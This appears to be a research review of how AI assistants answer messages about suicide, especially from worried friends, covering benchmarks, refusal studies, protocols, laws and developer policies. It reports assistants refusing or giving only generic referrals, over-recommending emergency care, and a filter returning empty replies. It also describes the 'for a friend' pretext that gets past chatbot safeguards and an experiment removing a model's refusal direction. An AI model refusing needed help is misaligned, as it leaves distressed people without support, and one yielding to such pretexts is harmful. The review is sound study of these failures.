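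These percentages don't measure the quality of the answers. "Call 911 now" is explicit information about what to do, so an assistant that said it to every friend would probably score close to 100%, as would one that explained when to call 911 and when to call 988. Grading the advice itself wouldn't distinguish these two assistants either, because the question contains no facts for a good answer to respond to. Stamatis and colleagues similarly warn about their results that directness is not by itself a measure of safety. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, and the team tested the models without the safety features that surround them in a finished product.

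The same study also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, shared for research with users' consent. In 80 of them, clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury that a separate safety system had missed, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80. Clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, all of which contained crisis resources. These figures are encouraging for people in distress, but the study mainly measured how often Ash failed to give resources, so an assistant that gave a crisis number to every user would have scored perfectly.

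### What assistants tell people in distress

The largest recent test concerns people who are in distress themselves. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist, with about ten criteria on average, and a clinician revised it. A criterion might require the reply to name 988. Three language models judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. The score is the share of criteria met, with more weight on those the clinician considered important.

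The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Most models avoided harm well but were poor at taking action. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, 70.3% for resources and 46.0% for de-escalation (practical steps to reduce the person's distress).

In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one resource that the clinician had asked for. This finding drew the most attention. In TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) presents the research as showing that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. This overstates the evidence, because a reply could name a crisis line and still count as a failure if it left out something else on the checklist. The researchers randomly sampled 200 of these incomplete conversations to see what help they did contain.

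| Help offered in the 200 incomplete conversations | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, at any point | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A named crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is typical, models offered no route to help in about 2% of conversations where they had recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). The larger figure, 18% with no route in the final reply, is partly due to the scoring, which looks only at the last message. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the assistant had mentioned a route earlier and then left it out.

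The 35.3% is consistent with the complaint that assistants send everyone to emergency services, even if it also shows that they refer people too little. Rein and colleagues say that the gap mostly reflects incomplete or generic guidance, which a blanket instruction would produce. Their benchmark also has no category for unnecessary referrals to emergency care. An assistant that added both 988 and 911 to every reply would probably meet many of the resource criteria, including in conversations where nobody needed an ambulance.

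The scores barely changed with the stage of the crisis, at 70.5% for suicidal thoughts, 70.0% for planning, 71.9% when the person was acting on those thoughts and 71.3% afterwards. The models were therefore hardly any better at the cases where a mistake matters most. But similar scores don't show that the models gave the same advice at every stage, because the clinicians wrote different criteria for each conversation. A model that adapted its advice perfectly would score 100% at every stage.

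Some of the missing resources may reflect a disagreement about what the person needed. The researchers showed 22 of the models their own reply next to one that met a criterion theirs had failed, and asked which was the better message to send. When the criterion concerned resources, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving the resource out. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it wrote the original reply, and the study can't show whether the clinicians or the models had the better standard.

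One model, Claude Fable 5, gave no instruction in 7.5% of conversations because its reply came back empty. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with a pattern of escalating distress but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide, so whatever filter was responsible reacted more to agitation than to danger. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic, which makes the model, or to the service they used to access it.

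None of DistressBench's 23 categories covers worried friends. A reply to a suicidal person can offer a crisis line as the next step, but a friend may also need to know whether to stay with the suicidal person, what to move out of their reach and what to do if they refuse to call. A model could do well on DistressBench and still answer these questions badly.

### Does the advice change with what the user says?

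*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this directly. In the study, 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. Each client revealed seven risk factors one at a time, in a different order, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past suicidal thoughts. After every reply, the therapist recorded whether it showed empathy, acknowledged the risk, encouraged the client to seek help, named a specific service or invited the client to keep talking.

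In nearly all of 829 replies, the model encouraged the client to seek some kind of help, whichever risk factor the client had mentioned. This encouragement was therefore close to a blanket instruction. The model named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited the client to continue the conversation in 14%.

The specific referrals varied with what the client disclosed. The odds that the model named a service were about 40 times as high after a client mentioned a past suicide attempt as after one mentioned hopelessness. They were 27 times as high for past suicidal thoughts and 22 times as high for past self-injury without suicidal intent. The model may have been reacting to words such as "suicide" rather than to the amount of danger. A past attempt can matter a great deal, but a listener can't tell from it whether the person is about to act tonight.

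Invitations to keep talking also became rarer as the conversations went on. For a client who mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of receiving one was 5% on average but only 0.8% by the seventh message. A friend treated the same way might get a hotline number but no chance to explain that she has no plan or has just made one.

This is a careful study of one fairly small model, which the researchers compare to GPT-4o mini, so its percentages can't be applied to current assistants. Only one therapist rated each reply, the same one who had written the message.

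GPT-4o recommended hospital for every suicidal veteran, which is the closest example of a blanket instruction in the research, but it was a 2024 model doing a clinician's job. The 15 newer chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested on psychiatric cases did vary their advice. They got nearly half of the routine cases right, which would have been impossible if they had sent everyone to emergency care. They still erred heavily towards urgency, so there is better evidence that assistants recommend emergency care too readily than that they give everyone the same instruction.

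That test can't show how changing a single fact would affect the advice to a friend. Its main results don't separate relatives' messages from patients' own, and its cases differ in much more than the degree of suicidal danger.

### Inaccurate, generic and foreign referrals

An assistant that picks the right kind of service can still give the wrong details. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Pichowicz and colleagues of 29 chatbots, some general-purpose and some made for mental health. Most provided emergency resources when a user showed signs of suicide risk, but they often couldn't give accurate information about those resources. A friend who dials a number that doesn't work loses time and may not know where to look next.

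The review also describes a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content. Zuromski and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have become so cautious that they miss chances to support people in crisis. Useful content for a bystander would include advice to ask about suicide directly and to put distance between the person and any means of suicide. A reply that gives only a phone number omits this advice, even if the number is correct.

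A referral also helps only if someone acts on it. In a small set of interviews that the review cites, adults who had used chatbots during a crisis said they had not called the crisis lines the chatbots suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which could receive such referrals, but this finding does not favor crisis lines. A worried friend may be more willing to call than the person in crisis, though nobody seems to have measured that.

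An assistant can also give a number for the wrong country. It may have to guess the country from the language of the question or the user's rough location. The suicidal person may be somewhere else, so an American asking about a friend in London may get 988.

There is some evidence on how assistants handle languages other than English. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three mental health questions in seven languages. One question was about crisis resources for suicidal thoughts. Answers in English cited an average of 12.3 sources, and answers in the other languages cited an average of 9.2. ChatGPT cited no sources in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 23% of its answers in Japanese. Google's AI Overview cited none in 30% of its answers in Hindi.

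Answers in the languages with the least online material cited few local sources. Websites under the national domain of a country that uses the language made up 38.0% of citations for Japanese and Spanish, 20.8% for Ukrainian and Hindi, and 3.3% for Twi and Nepali. Nguyen and colleagues note that this measure doesn't count translated pages on foreign sites. Answers to Spanish questions often linked to the Spanish pages of American government websites. Those pages suit a Spanish speaker in Texas, but the crisis numbers on them may not help someone in Bogotá.

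The study counted links, not phone numbers, and combined its results for the crisis question with those for two others, so it doesn't show how often these products give a crisis line for the wrong country. DistressBench doesn't show this either, because its criteria assume American services. Until someone tests this, a friend outside the United States should tell the assistant which country the person he is worried about is in.

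### A test that would settle the question

A matched test would give an assistant pairs of messages from someone worried about a friend, with each pair differing in only one fact. Researchers could start with the four messages about the friend with and without a plan. They could add a fifth in which she has taken something to end her life but feels fine, and a sixth in which she is miserable about her job but has no suicidal thoughts. Each case would need many wordings, from a full account to a single sentence from someone frightened.

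Only some of these cases have an undisputed answer. She clearly needs 911 if she has taken something or is about to act on her plan, and clearly doesn't if she has no plan or is only miserable about her job. SAMHSA and Healthwise disagree about the two middle cases, so researchers should report those separately and count neither answer as an error.

The raters should record whether each reply tells the friend to call 911 outright, tells him to call only under a stated condition, or doesn't tell him to call. Searching the replies for "911" would wrongly count conditional advice, such as "Call 911 if she has taken anything, otherwise call 988 together", as a blanket instruction.

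The result then needs two numbers. Let *h* be the share of clear emergencies in which the assistant tells the friend outright to call 911, and *f* the share of clear non-emergencies in which it does the same. The difference,

*D* = *h* − *f*,

measures how far the advice depends on the danger. The assistants below are invented.

| Assistant | *h* | *f* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells every friend to call 911 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
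| Never tells a friend to call 911 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Catches every emergency but is over-cautious | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| Separates the cases well | 95% | 10% | 85 points |

The first two assistants both have a *D* of zero, although one never misses an emergency and the other misses them all. Researchers should therefore publish *h* and *f* as well as *D*. A test that includes only emergencies, or that checks only for missing resources, can't distinguish the first assistant from the last.

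Repeating one message 100 times, as RAND did, shows how consistent an assistant is but not how it handles a different wording. Researchers would need about 60 independently written messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

They should also send the assistant the same facts in messages from the suicidal person, a friend in the room and a friend in another country. If *D* is high when she writes and low when her friend does, the assistant can judge the danger but doesn't use that judgement when a bystander asks. Comparing the replies to the two friends would show whether it adapts the phone number and practical advice to each friend's location.

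To code the practical advice, researchers could adapt the scheme in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). It records whether a reply tells a suicidal user to remove or hand over the means of suicide, go where other people are, put off acting, or ask someone present to stay with them. A version for bystanders would instead code whether the assistant told the friend to stay with the suicidal person and move the means out of their reach.

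The raters should count refusals too. Saying that a question is "for a friend" is a known way to get around an assistant's safeguards. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old. When the chatbot refused to answer, the researchers said the question was for a friend or for a presentation, and the chatbot then often answered. Developers have reason to be wary of the phrase, but an assistant that distrusts every mention of a friend will fail people whose friends really are in danger. The test messages should ask only how to help, so that the assistant has no good reason to refuse.

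A single reply isn't enough to judge an assistant that begins by asking what has happened. It might give every friend the same first reply, such as "Has she hurt herself or taken anything?", and still send each one to the right service two messages later. In a second round, a researcher could play the friend from a script, waiting for the assistant to ask before revealing whether the person at risk has taken anything, has a plan or intends to act tonight.

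## Why do assistants give general instructions, and what have developers changed?

An assistant may give a worried friend only general instructions because the friend's message leaves out the important facts, or because the assistant learned in training to associate the subject of suicide with refusing. Its developer may also fear a lawsuit, or have given it a rule that requires a referral but doesn't specify which one. Researchers have tested the role of refusal, but the evidence for the other explanations is mostly indirect.

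### Missing facts

The man with the worrying text message gives an assistant very little information, so a general first answer is understandable. The assistant could also ask him what has happened, but older assistants rarely asked questions. In early 2024, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues entered ten suicide-related searches into five AI tools, three times each, for *The Goldilocks Zone* (2025). Only 17 of the 150 replies contained a follow-up question.

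The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested often recommended care that was too urgent even though they had complete case descriptions, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

### Training that ties suicide to refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, including requests for help with self-harm. A model may then learn to refuse whenever suicide comes up, even if the person only wants support. For example, when Van Meter and colleagues told ChatGPT that they felt depressed and asked how to think more positively, it gave a detailed, evidence-based plan. When they changed "depressed" to "suicidal", it replied that it wasn't equipped to help and told them to talk to a professional, friend or relative.

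But ChatGPT consistently gave detailed advice when asked how best to help a suicidal person, so the topic alone didn't always lead to a refusal. Gemini was more cautious in RAND's test of 2024 models. HealthDay's *Chatbots Give Users 'Inconsistent' Info on Suicide, Study Finds* (2025) reports that Gemini was less likely to answer directly, even when asked about national statistics.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, studied refusal in eight newer or smaller models. They used 3,247 social media posts about suicide or self-harm and treated each as a message from the person in distress. Each model answered the posts under four conditions: with the post alone, with labels describing signs of risk, with a response protocol that clinicians helped write, and with both.

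Another language model then judged the replies. It counted replies as refusals if they declined to help, offered only generic sympathy, or referred the person to someone else without engaging with what they had written. It also checked for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The table shows results for three of the models on 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people.

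| Model and outcome | Post alone | With labels | With protocol | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini: refused | 21.5% | 18.6% | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4-mini: at least one fault | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: refused | 12.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: at least one fault | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash: refused | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash: at least one fault | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

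Five of the eight models refused fewer than 3% of posts in every dataset, even without the protocol. The study counted a bare referral as a refusal, so these models rarely replied with only a referral. But it didn't check whether replies that engaged with someone's troubles still ended with the same instruction for everybody.

Telling a model, through labels, that a post showed signs of risk often made its replies worse. For posts from X, Gemma-3-27B gave inaccurate information in 13.6% of its replies without the labels and 63.2% with them. Across the models, inaccuracies included irrelevant resources and advice to seek more urgent help than the case needed. A warning that someone may be suicidal therefore doesn't show how urgent the case is, and may lead a model to overestimate the urgency.

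The researchers also looked for the source of the refusals inside the models. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm, and took the difference:

*d* = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

This "refusal direction" also predicted which distressed posts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would explicitly refuse. Given one refused post and one answered post, it ranked the refused one higher 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% for random guessing.

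The researchers then removed the direction from the activations while the model was writing. If *h* is a set of activations and *u* is *d* scaled to length 1, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.

This nearly eliminated explicit refusals in both models, but it didn't make the replies safer. In a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, the share of replies with at least one fault rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide.

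The protocol did more than reduce refusals. When the researchers partly restored Phi-4-mini's tendency to refuse while keeping the protocol in place, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies contained a fault.

Together, these experiments give good evidence that general refusal training causes some of the refusals suicidal people receive, at least in two small models. They don't show that it causes models to give friends general advice. A developer who only trained a model to refuse less could end up with longer replies that are no better.

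### A protocol that puts different cases together

The clinicians' protocol also merges different cases. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the same three levels of concern: crisis, elevated and standard. The crisis level includes anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts, a wish to die, a plan, an intention to act or a past attempt, so someone with passing thoughts of death gets the same script as someone who is about to act.

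The script requires the model to express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, and advise them to call 911 or go to an emergency room if they feel they might act on suicidal thoughts. The model must then give the 988 number, encourage the person to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. The whole reply should be under about 150 words.

If the man's friend described her own situation to an assistant using this protocol, all four versions from the earlier example would be at the crisis level, from thoughts without a plan to a plan she intends to carry out tonight. But the script would tell her to call 911 only if she felt she might act, which is a broader condition than the one in SAMHSA's table.

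The script has a serious gap for someone who has already acted on suicidal thoughts. A woman who took something an hour ago and now regrets it may feel that she won't do anything more, so the condition for calling 911 wouldn't apply to her even though she needs an ambulance. The script also forbids general advice and problem-solving, which leaves no obvious place to tell someone to put distance between themselves and the means of suicide.

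The protocol fits a worried friend even less well, because its levels depend on what "the writer" expresses about themselves. Read literally, it puts a calm message about somebody else at the standard level, where the model shouldn't mention crisis resources unless the post calls for them. The friend's message would call for them, but the protocol has no script for replying to a bystander.

Goel and colleagues designed the study to test whether a model explains distress differently when a person mentions their identity. They added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" to otherwise identical posts and compared the replies of six models. Without the protocol, some replies invented a cause. One changed a person's "financial worries" to "your immigration status". In one dataset, Gemini-3.8-Flash blamed distress on the person's identity in 8.7% of replies to people who mentioned a marginalised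 identity and 0.3% to those who mentioned a majority one.

With the protocol, these explanations fell to less than 1% of replies across the models in both datasets of suicidal posts, and 93–100% of replies offered a crisis resource. A fixed script helps here because it leaves the model less room to make unsupported assumptions. But the researchers counted 988, text lines and emergency services as one category, so we can't tell from their results whether the model chose the right one.

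### Fear of liability

Van Meter and colleagues argue that developers have to balance the risk to users against the risk to their own institutions. An assistant with too much freedom might say something harmful. Replies with almost no content protect the company better but leave a distressed person without help. The "Goldilocks zone" of their title is the middle ground, where an assistant gives useful, evidence-based support without adding much danger.

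Researchers who tested five AI tools suspect that companies have been cautious for legal reasons. American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content, but the researchers say a company whose AI tool writes its own content could be liable for harm. Across the five tools, 79% of replies were supportive, but only 24% included a crisis hotline number and very few gave evidence-based prevention advice. Only the version of GPT-4 run inside a healthcare institution gave the same replies in every session, which fits the idea that institutions prefer predictable answers.

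Other results fit the liability explanation less well. Eight of Copilot's 30 replies contained harmful material, mostly in links, although a lawsuit could have cost Microsoft a lot. Fear of liability also doesn't explain why ChatGPT left out a hotline number, since adding one would have been an easy way to look responsible. The study examined replies, not company decisions, so its claim about motives is a guess. Families have since sued AI companies over suicides, and that pressure could lead to better safeguards or to more defensive replies.

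The argument still identifies an important difference in who is harmed by each mistake. A company may face a lawsuit if its assistant misses an emergency, but an unneeded call harms the friend and the suicidal person. In the threshold formula from the earlier section, a company that counted only its own losses would set the harm of an unneeded call near zero and recommend 911 at almost any level of risk.

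### Laws and rules that require a referral

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must show a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report yearly how many notices they issued. New York has a similar law for AI companions.

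These laws don't require chatbots to send everyone to 911. A notice listing 988 would satisfy California's referral requirement whether the user had passing thoughts of suicide or had just taken an overdose, even though the second person needs an ambulance. The annual count will show how often operators refer people, but not whether they refer them to the right service.

The California law's duty to refer applies when users express suicidal thoughts of their own, so a question about a friend doesn't clearly trigger it. The law also covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it is debatable whether it covers general-purpose assistants. It can't have caused the generic replies of early 2024, because it didn't exist yet.

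Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) has a similarly broad rule that Claude should point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever instructions it has from the business using it. This is a sensible minimum for an overdose. It doesn't settle what Claude should tell someone whose friend has a suicide plan but won't act on it tonight, because somebody still has to decide whether her life is at risk.

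### What the developers say their assistants do

Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote *AI and Suicide Prevention* for a workshop held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies. The paper compares AI companies' public policies as of February 2026.

| Developer | Approach to a user at risk |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT responds with empathy, may suggest a short grounding exercise, and directs the user to crisis lines and professional care |
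| Anthropic | A classifier detects talk of suicide or self-harm and shows a crisis banner; automated tests check that Claude doesn't simply agree with hopeless thoughts |
| Google | Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if a prompt very probably concerns suicide or self-harm |

OpenAI and Google differ most over whether the assistant should keep talking. Ending the conversation prevents the assistant from giving a harmful reply, but also from asking whether the person has already taken something. A banner like Anthropic's can show a crisis number beside an answer, so the assistant can still ask questions.

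All three approaches treat the user as the person at risk, and the comparison lists no separate advice for worried friends. A system that reacts to the word "suicide" could show the banner to a friend who is asking how to keep somebody else safe, or cut off the conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) broadly describes the company's goal as recognising distress and connecting people with care, with guidance from experts. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of risk, refuse requests for harmful information, encourage users to contact someone they trust or a professional, and connect them with local services such as 988.

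Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI found its safeguards became less reliable over long conversations. An assistant might therefore handle a friend's first question well but be less careful an hour later, when the situation has changed.

### Chatbots as gatekeepers

Some people in crisis never contact a hotline. Before the workshop, one participant asked whether chatbots could act as gatekeepers, as some relatives and teachers are trained to do. The chatbot would ask enough questions to direct the person to a crisis service, but wouldn't replace that service.

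This proposal would fix a weakness of giving someone only a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. They also cite research in which a "warm handoff", where a provider introduces the patient directly to the next service, worked better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. It is unclear whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff.

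A chatbot cannot hear a slurred voice, notice a weapon on the table or stay until help arrives, as a human gatekeeper can. Even for human gatekeepers, the evidence that they reduce suicidal behaviour is mixed. Asking questions would also be harmful if it delayed a call about an overdose.

The idea makes more sense when a friend is using the chatbot, because the friend can do the gatekeeper's job. The assistant can tell him which question to ask next and what the answer means. If he first writes that the person he is worried about has a suicide plan, the assistant can ask whether she has the means to carry it out and what she has said about tonight.

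### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

A referral can fail even when the chatbot gives the right number. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist, so her parents and friend had no chance to help. ChatGPT had recommended 988, but nobody knows whether she contacted it.

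In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets adult ChatGPT users name a Trusted Contact, such as a friend or relative. If monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. According to IT Brief, it also encourages the user to contact that person directly and suggests ways to start the conversation.

Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send an alert by email, text message or the app. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says the alert tells the contact that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and encourages them to check in. The alert links to expert guidance on sensitive conversations but includes no chat details or transcripts. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults* quotes the company as saying it aims to finish these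 reviews in under an hour.

A friend who receives this alert knows that something is wrong, but not whether the person has hurt herself, has a plan or intends to act tonight. Withholding these details protects her privacy and may make people more willing to sign up. But the friend then has to find out the most urgent facts himself, so he should phone her straight away. If nobody can reach her, he should ask for a welfare check.

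An hour can be too long, since some people attempt suicide within minutes of deciding to. If the conversation shows that an attempt is under way, ChatGPT should tell the user to call emergency services at once, without waiting for the review. The alert is more useful for a crisis that lasts for days, when a friend still has time to visit.

The feature can help only people who know about it. In September, NPR (2026) investigated how users would learn about it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a message about it. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature during setup. When she asked about it through voice chat, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted it existed.

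This was an informal test with a handful of users. Raila told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice chat. She said ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who are typing if it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. She described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally every user would hear about the feature before an emergency. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman noted that people who are seriously considering suicide often see themselves as a burden, so they may not want to name anyone. She thinks the feature could help some people, but wants research on its effects before she believes that it saves lives.

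### Is one simple instruction better?

A developer could still decide to have an assistant tell every worried friend to call 911. A frightened person can follow one instruction more easily than a set of conditions, and both the person and the assistant may misjudge the facts those conditions depend on. An unneeded call usually does less harm than a missed overdose, and a company can check and translate one sentence much more reliably than thousands of different answers.

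In the protocol studies, a short script greatly reduced both refusals and faults in most comparisons, even in small models. But that script included a condition for calling 911, and nobody compared it with a version that told everyone to call 911. The results give some support for short, clear instructions, but they don't show that instructions should ignore how urgent the case is.

The objection to sending everyone to 911 is that most people with suicidal thoughts don't need an emergency crew, and the call would expose them to harm for no benefit. Friends may also learn to ignore advice if it is the same for a sad message as for an overdose, though nobody has measured this.

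Developers can keep most of the simplicity of a general instruction with two sentences: "If she has hurt herself, taken anything or is about to act, call 911 now. Otherwise, call 988 with her." An assistant could say this to any friend in the United States who hasn't already described an emergency, and the friend would still call 911 or 988 depending on the situation.
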